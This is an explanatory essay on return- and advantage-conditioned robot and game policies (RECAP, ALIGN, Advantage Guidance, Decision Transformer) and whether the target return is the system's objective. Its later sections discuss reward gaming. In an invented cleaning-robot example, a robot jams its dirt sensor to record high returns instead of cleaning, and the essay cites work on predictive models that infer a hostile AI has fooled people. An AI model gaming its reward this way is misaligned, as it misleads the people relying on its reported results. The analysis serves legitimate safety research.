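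Amin and colleagues did not compare two labels against a graded scale. In the peer-reviewed version of *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) say that the threshold and the labelling of corrections worked well in practice but may not be the best choices.

### Turning up the label's influence

During training, the procedure leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the same network learns to act with and without it. At run time, a program can then exaggerate the difference between the two, a technique known as *classifier-free guidance*:

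new P(action) is proportional to P(action | no label) × [P(action | positive) / P(action | no label)]^β

With β = 1, this is the ordinary policy for the positive label. Suppose there are only two actions, and the positive label raises the first one's probability from 20% to 40% and lowers the second one's from 80% to 60%. With β = 2, their weights are 0.2 × (0.4/0.2)² = 0.8 and 0.8 × (0.6/0.8)² = 0.45, so the first action's probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.45) = 64%.

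The network refines random noise into a movement in steps, and the program applies the exaggeration at each step. Large values of β push the movements to the edge of what the network has learned and can make the robot too aggressive. Amin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the threshold during training, and use β between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helps.

### What the company measured

Physical Intelligence ran all the tests itself, and human raters judged whether each attempt succeeded. The success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. On that task and on making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled after training on the robot's own attempts, and failures fell by about half. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model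 often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

The company's article also claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. This does not fit the paper. If the final rate is above 90% and failures halved, the earlier rate was above 80%, so it can't have doubled. The two statements may refer to different starting models.

These results combine the effect of the labels with that of new data and human corrections. The fairest test of the labels was on the T-shirts and shorts task, where Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to train models with two other methods. One method gave more weight to movements with a high advantage, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Both models completed far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP, which is good evidence that labels are an effective way to use such data. But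 the comparison didn't include the finished model with the negative label, so it doesn't show how much the robot's behaviour depends on which label it gets.

### Does the label reach the movements?

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, suspected that a text label has little effect because it must pass through the language part of the model before it reaches the part that produces movements. To test this, they changed only the label, keeping the camera image and random noise fixed, and measured how consistently the predicted movement changed. The change was small when the label entered as text and largest when the label scaled and shifted the signals in every layer of the movement network. The stepwise aligner uses returns in a similar way.

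They also tested success on two real robot arms. For each task, the training data contained 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with many retries, and each method had 30 attempts:

| Task | Strongest earlier method with two labels | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Hanging a key | 33.3% | 56.7% |

On the key task, this is 10 successes against 17, a difference that could be due to chance. ALIGN also uses a different network to assign the labels, but Wang and colleagues ran a separate comparison that changed only how the label entered the model. Success was generally higher when the label had more effect on the movements. On the bowl task, their version of RECAP's labelling missed 29% of the useful moments, so the labels may account for some of the weakness.

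Other groups have kept the text labels. *DistAL* (2026) uses the same two phrases and the 30% rule with an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The method worked best when training changed the movement network but not the language part.

### Asking for an exact advantage

Zhou and Levine tested a graded label on 20 simulated tasks. They requested different advantages from an ordinary advantage-conditioned policy and estimated the advantages of the actions it chose. The policy often chose equally good actions whatever the request, and when the request was high, the actions often had lower advantages than requested. Changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Using a transformer did not fix the problem.

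Zhou and Levine traced the cause to training. When they replaced the true advantages with random ones, the network's updates pointed in almost the same direction. The network could reduce its error without using the advantage label, just as Decision Transformer can without using the target return.

The method, Advantage Guidance, makes two changes to training. First, one network learns plain imitation, and a second network, conditioned on an advantage, learns only the correction that advantage requires. Second, the imitation network generates several actions for each state, and a critic estimates their advantages. The conditioned network trains on these too, so it learns from actions of different quality in the same state. After these changes, the achieved advantages closely followed the requested ones.

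At run time, the goal is usually the best action and not an exact match. Ordinary guidance doesn't achieve this with a graded label, because it favours actions close to the requested advantage. Zhou and Levine instead use the difference between the policy's responses to a high and a low request. If the label equals the true advantage A plus normally distributed noise with variance σ², the squared terms cancel, and the policy weights each action by

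exp(w × (high request − low request) × A / σ²)

where w is the strength of the guidance. With w and σ² set to 1, the weights for three actions are as follows:

| Advantage of the action | Ordinary guidance, request of 1 | Contrast between requests of 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 54.6 |

The contrast always gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, whereas ordinary guidance gives the best action no more weight than the worst. Kumar and colleagues applied the same exponential weighting to returns.

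Zhou and Levine report that the method beat earlier ones on 26 simulated tasks. One of the weaker methods combined guidance with a two-way label, and they attribute its results to the information about quality that is lost with such a label. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of two labels against many. Both researchers also helped write the RECAP paper.

### Dials and switches

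A score label is a dial if performance follows it through several levels, and a switch if it only separates better from worse. The table lists the systems whose tests are described above in enough detail to judge:

| System | Label | Evidence that changing the label changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer for dialogue | Two scores | None: the tests requested only the high score |
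| RECAP | Positive or negative, as text | None: the tests requested only the positive label |
| ALIGN | Positive or negative, in every movement layer | Predicted movements change consistently |
| Ordinary advantage conditioning | Graded number | Weak response |
| Advantage Guidance | Graded number | Close tracking of requested advantages |

Only Advantage Guidance produces behaviour that tracks the requested score, and the tracking is in the estimated advantage of single actions in simulation. A policy that chooses slightly worse actions on request may still finish the task, so close tracking at each step does not guarantee a particular success rate over a whole episode.

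Users can also adjust the guidance strength, β, but they can't match its values to success rates. With a 30% threshold, RECAP's negative label covers the other 70% of the recorded movements, including much ordinary, competent work, so it isn't a request for failure. A user who chose it to make a robot deliberately clumsy would probably get one only a little slower than average.

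## Is the target return the system's objective?

Even a target return that works as a perfect dial may not be the system's objective. Someone who calls it one could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing the number changes what the agent does | The achieved return follows the target across a sweep |
| The system chooses its actions as means to reach the number | The agent picks the action that gives it the best chance of the number, even where the recorded agents usually got there another way |
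| Changing the number is enough to change what the system pursues | A user can redirect the agent to a different kind of outcome by changing only the number |

The sweeps in earlier sections largely establish that the target return changes behaviour when the recordings cover many levels of performance and the network uses the return input. Otherwise, the target may have very little effect. The other two claims are harder to test, because an agent could hit every target in a sweep even if both were false.

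### Why the number looks like an objective

The same network can play badly, well or somewhere in between, depending on the target return it is given. A developer's model card, *Decision Transformer Pocket*, describes an agent in a corridor with a nearby reward worth 0.4 and a treasure worth more. To reach the treasure, the agent must walk away from the nearby reward, fetch a key and pass through a door. The card reports that the agent took the nearby reward in all 300 episodes with a target of 0.4, and the treasure in all 300 with a target of 1.0. Its behaviour at the higher target looks a lot like planning.

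The program also updates the target as rewards arrive, much as a thermostat keeps comparing the set temperature with the room's.

Finally, a user can read the target return and change it without retraining. An agent trained to maximise reward has no such input, and whatever it pursues is spread across its weights, where nobody can simply look it up.

These are real advantages, but they don't show that the network chooses means to an end. An ordinary program outside the network does the subtraction, and the network may respond only weakly to the result, as Tanaka and colleagues found with an Ant agent. Imitation would also produce the corridor result if some of the 4,000 recorded episodes reached the treasure.

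### Imitating the episodes that got the return

The trained policy predicts what recorded agents did before a given return, so the target return may only be a label that selects which behaviour to imitate. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post on Decision Transformer, says that a model trained on human games and given a high target score will try to play "like a human who gets a high score".

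In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom (2023) trained a three-layer Decision Transformer, MemoryDT, that can be used to study this reading. In its task, an agent sees either a ball or a key at the start of a corridor, walks to the other end, and gets a reward if it goes to the matching object. The training data were 24,000 episodes recorded from one agent that had already learned the task. That agent acted normally in a third of the episodes and much more randomly in the rest.

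With a target of 0.9, MemoryDT walks to the matching object, and with a target of 0 it walks to the other one. A low target also makes its choices more erratic, and it gives some probability to useless actions such as dropping an object it isn't carrying. It therefore acts like the more random player as well as getting a low score. When Bloom moved the agent off its usual route, its later choices again resembled the random player's. This fits the conjecture by Chen and colleagues that a transformer can infer from recent steps which recorded policy it is continuing.

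The target return selects episodes, and these need not resemble the play of any one recorded player. In one situation, MemoryDT with a target of 0 turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time, while an agent that turned at random at the end of the corridor would do so about half the time. This follows from the formula for the trained policy, because wrong turns are far more common among episodes that returned 0 than among episodes in general. The policy for 0 therefore turns the wrong way more often than even the random player did. A user who asks for a low return may get failure that looks deliberate instead of clumsy.

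The reward in this task is higher for a faster finish, but MemoryDT did not learn that relationship. Its target return did little more than distinguish success from failure.

### Does the agent choose the best way to reach the number?

In the gambling example from the section on luck, the trained policy doesn't always act as it would if its objective were to get exactly the target return. With a target of 5, it takes a0, the only action that can return 5. An agent with that objective would do the same, so this choice doesn't show whether the policy has it. With a target of 1, such an agent would always take a2, which returns 1 every time, but the trained policy takes the risky a1 a third of the time.

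In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found a further difference concerning the agent's own later moves. In their game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses.

The best strategy is to play three diamonds. But suppose the recorded players chose at random. A diamond start then won only a quarter of the time, because the player usually didn't follow it with two more diamonds, while a heart start won half the time. On average, three of every eight games were wins, and two of those three began with a heart. A network conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

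Yet after a diamond start, the same network would always play two more diamonds, because every recorded win from there continued that way. It would therefore win every time it started with a diamond. The network's first move reflects how the random players continued, not how the network itself would. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

They show that further training on the agent's own play removes the problem. For the card game, each round of keeping the agent's wins and training on them doubles the odds of a diamond start:

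| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Conditioned on winning | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| After one more round | 50% | 75% |
| After two more rounds | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| After three more rounds | 80% | 90% |

This example works only if the result after a heart depends on luck. If it depended on the later cards instead, the conditioned agent would win from either start, and its choice of first card would make no difference.

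Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of training converge to a best policy when there are finitely many states and actions, the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, and the first policy has some chance of taking each action. Whether an agent acts as if it were choosing the best means therefore depends on its training history. After one round on recordings of others, its choices depend on how those others continued. After many rounds on its own play with the same request, its behaviour approaches that of an agent that chooses the best means, even though it is still trained only to imitate. Training with several different requests can undo this because of the averaging problem described earlier.

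Their tic-tac-toe experiment only partly supports the theory. They trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as a half. Moving first, the network averaged 0.71, although a careful human wins nearly every such game. Two rounds of further training on its own games raised the average to 0.83. They also measured how much the request changes the network's choices, which should shrink as incoherence disappears. That measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decrease only after many rounds, so the higher score doesn't show that the incoherence had begun to shrink.

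Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could leave such limitations in place on purpose. A capable model that treats its own later moves as likely to be poor would avoid strategies, including harmful ones, that need several good moves in a row. Training the model on its own output would weaken this protection, and they note that such training is central to how developers turn language models into assistants.

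### What the return token does inside a network

Behaviour can show that an agent fails to choose the best means, but looking inside the network shows what it does instead. Bloom did this in an earlier study, *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023). The agent moves on a grid with drifting obstacles. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, hitting a wall or an obstacle pays −1 and ends the episode, and running out of time pays 0. Bloom trained a network with one layer and two attention heads, whose only inputs were the current state and the return-to-go. It learned three different behaviours:

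| Target | Hits walls | Hits obstacles | Enters the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | No | Yes | No |
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 0.9 | No | No | Yes |

The agent matched its target at all three of these values, but not between 0 and 0.9. With a target of 0.3, for example, it got about 0.8. Bloom attributes this to the recordings, which contained many more episodes with returns near 0.8.

The most informative detail is in the first row. Walking into a wall also gives −1, and it is a simple way to fail because walls don't move. An agent that used any available means to get a return of −1 would have no reason to avoid walls, but this one avoided them at every target.

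Bloom traced this to how the network received its observations. Each type of object and colour had a code number, and the wall's colour had the highest code on the grid. A rough calculation for the square directly ahead scored moving forward relative to turning right at −3.17 if the square held a wall, 0.14 if it held an obstacle and 1.42 if it held the goal. The network computes this contribution before the return token has any effect, so it is the same at every target.

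The network represents the target return simply, by multiplying it by a learned vector. When an attention head passes the result on, a high target makes the agent more likely to move forward but has little effect on the choice between left and right. When something is directly ahead, one of the heads takes its information from the state instead of the return, which makes the agent less likely to move forward.

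Bloom then switched off parts of the network in turn, by replacing their output with its average:

- Without the first attention head, an agent with a target of −1 entered the goal from above, which it had avoided before.
- Without the second head, an agent with a target of 0.9 ran into obstacles.
- Without the layer that follows attention, an agent with a target of −1 approached the goal from the left.

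The network therefore used different parts to avoid the goal on request, depending on the direction of approach. Bloom describes the result as a set of rules that link a level of return and a feature of the state to an action. Nothing in the analysis suggests a general procedure for working out which actions would lead to the requested return.

The evidence is limited. Bloom removed some standard components and tuned the training to make the network easier to interpret, and called the analysis a proof of concept. A larger network trained on a harder task might contain something closer to a search. An attempt to trace the return through the three layers of MemoryDT gave a puzzling result that Bloom suspected might be a mistake.

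### Predicting reward without pursuing it

A network can contain accurate information about what earns reward and still not act to get it. An experiment by Chen and colleagues illustrates this in an environment called Key-to-Door. The agent passes through a room with a key, then an empty room, then a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1, but only if the agent picked up the key. The recordings consist of random movement, which succeeds about 3% of the time.

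Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer, trained on 10,000 such episodes and given a target of 1, succeeded 94.6% of the time. Cloning only the best episodes succeeded 95.1% of the time, and cloning all of them 1.6%.

Chen and colleagues then changed the network to predict returns as well as actions, and stopped giving it a starting return. The network accurately learned what earns the reward. Its estimate of the chance of success changed during an episode with events such as picking up the key, and its attention concentrated on the steps at which the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

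If this network had to act without a user and drew its starting return from its own predictions, it would draw 0 about 97% of the time, because random movement fails that often. It would then wander like the recorded agent. Accurate prediction gives the network no reason to favour a 1 over a 0, and that preference comes from the user who types in a 1.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, draw a similar distinction for large language models. They describe a predictive model as one that outputs whatever observation is most likely to come next, whereas an agent with its own goal chooses the output that best achieves that goal. Both need a good model of the world, so having one does not show which of the two a system is. A Decision Transformer trained only on recordings fits their description of a predictor, and the user chooses the observation it conditions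 on.

A network can also get better at predicting its success without succeeding much more often. Douglas and colleagues trained a network on experts who opened a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but the network could learn only the ten settings that never changed and had to guess the last five. Since the experts always succeeded, the network at first predicted success for its own guesses too. After more training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as such, the error in these predictions fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

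### How much reward, but not for what

A target return specifies an amount of reward. Whoever chose the reward and labelled the recorded episodes decided what that amount measures. If a cleaning robot's reward is the dirt it collects, raising the target from 40 to 60 means asking it to collect more dirt. No target value can specify that it should clean quietly or leave the papers on the desk alone. To ask for either, someone has to calculate a new reward from the recorded states, relabel the episodes and train again.

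A target return can still select between outcomes if the reward's designer gave them different returns. In the corridor, targets of 0.4 and 1.0 correspond to different objects, and in HalfCheetah the target sets the speed because most of the reward is for speed. No target can select between two outcomes with the same return.

In MemoryDT, the agent's choice of object depends on an internal signal that the target return doesn't control. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in the network's internal signals that encodes whether the object at the start was a ball or a key. With the target return unchanged, they reversed this signal by adding distracting items to the observation and by editing the signal directly, and both methods worked as well as swapping the object itself.

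Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that selecting agents for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object, training cannot distinguish agents that seek the goal from agents that seek red things. The same ambiguity affects return labels. In Bloom's grid with the obstacles, the goal was always in the corner and the same colour. A network asked for a return of 0.9 might respond to the corner, the colour or the goal itself, and the requested return does not distinguish between them. Moving the goal in a test would help show which. Bloom proposed varying its position and colour in later work.

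Turner mainly claims that trained agents do not come to pursue reward. Reward shapes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and these may concern something other than reward, such as pizza or putting away trash. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that adjust a policy directly according to the reward it earns and use no model of the environment. Return-conditioned training falls outside that limit, because the return is only an input and does not strengthen any computations. Still, Bloom agreed with a reader that the grid results illustrate Turner's point, since an accident of how the input represented walls and obstacles had shaped the network's behaviour.

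One answer to the objection about content is to ask for something other than a return. *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching* (2021) treats the return as one case of a general recipe: choose a feature of each step and a way to combine it over the rest of the episode, then give the result to the network as the request. Summing rewards gives ordinary Decision Transformer. One version handles *state-marginal matching*, in which the agent's visits to different states should follow a requested distribution. Another takes its request from a demonstration, so the agent can imitate a behaviour after a single example, and the paper reports that this version did so much better than simple variants of Decision Transformer.

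This answers part of the objection, because a request to spend half the time at walking pace and half at a run describes what the agent should do, while a return of 500 could come from many different mixtures of speeds. But users can still ask only for features that somebody chose before training. A more detailed request also tends to match fewer recorded episodes, which worsens the problem of return coverage. And these requests are still labels for which recordings to imitate, most clearly when the request is itself a demonstration.

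### When the recorded reward is wrong

A target return also specifies only the recorded return, so an episode can meet a target of 100 even if its reward was measured wrongly. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit in predictive models, which a user can condition on observations but not on facts. In their example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If the user asks for a future in which the camera shows the diamond, the possibilities include futures in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens.

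An example with invented numbers, which comes from none of these works, shows what this can do. A cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each unit of dirt that its sensor registers. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the honest returns never exceed 60. In 20 of the episodes the robot bumped its sensor against a table leg. In 10 of those the sensor jammed and recorded a return of 100, and in the other 10 it worked properly and recorded 30. The table shows what different requests would select:

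| Request | Matching episodes | Share with a jammed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain cloning) | 1,000 | 1% |
| A return in the top 20% | 200 | 5% |
| A return in the top 5% | 50 | 20% |
| Exactly 100 | 10 | 100% |
| Exactly 60 | Honest ones only | 0% |

A user who asks for 100, the highest return in the data, gets a robot that bumps its sensor every time, because every episode with that return included a bump. If the sensor had jammed at random, regardless of what the robot did, the robot's behaviour in the ten faulty episodes would be like its behaviour in any others, and the request would produce average cleaning. The user doesn't get the best cleaning in either case.

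Replacing each label with the average return for that kind of behaviour would not help. The 20 episodes with a bump average 65, which is higher than any correctly recorded return, so bumping would still rank first. A value-based method trained on the same recordings would make the same mistake. One advantage of return conditioning is that a user who notices the gap between 60 and 100 in the recorded returns can enter 60 without retraining. A fault that recorded 55 would be much harder to spot, and no target near the top of the range would reliably avoid it.

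The forum post on Decision Transformer is more optimistic about this kind of problem. It argues that agents built this way are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward, because they imitate people. If no human in the recordings ever breaks a vase, a model trained on them is unlikely to break one, even if the reward ignores vases. The post compares three ways of choosing the target:

- A fixed, acceptable return makes the agent resemble a *satisficer*, which settles for a result that is good enough.
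- A percentile of past returns, such as the 95th, makes it resemble a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary behaviour.
- A preference that grows exponentially with the return makes it much more like an optimiser, and the post regards this choice as the riskiest.

This argument works for behaviour absent from the recordings, but less well for behaviour that is merely rare. In the robot example, asking for the top 5% makes the fault 20 times as common as in the data, and asking for 100 makes it 100 times as common. The post also warns that an agent that trains on its own episodes could come to treat such behaviour as normal and highly rewarded. It calls its arguments suggestive sketches. Chen and colleagues warn that someone with bad intentions could design the reward so that asking for a high return produces unintended behaviour.

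Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. With a target of 100, the robot behaves much like one, because it jams its sensor instead of cleaning. With a target of 60, the same network cleans the floor. The term normally describes a lasting trait of a trained agent, but here whether it applies depends on the target and on what the recordings contain.

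Hubinger and colleagues also explain why an extreme request is more dangerous than a modest one. A good predictive model answers a request by inferring what would most likely have produced the requested observation. If that observation is very unlikely under ordinary conditions, the best explanation may be a strange one. In their example, a model asked for a complete solution, dated today, to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) might infer that a hostile AI had fooled everyone. Similarly, a jammed sensor could explain a reading that shows an impossibly clean floor.

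To fix misleading requests, such as one that a work of fiction would also satisfy, they suggest conditioning on more observations that are hard to fake together. For a research paper, these might include independent reviews and signed endorsements. The robot's owner could ask for both a high sensor reading and a heavy dust bin, provided someone had weighed the bin after each recorded episode.
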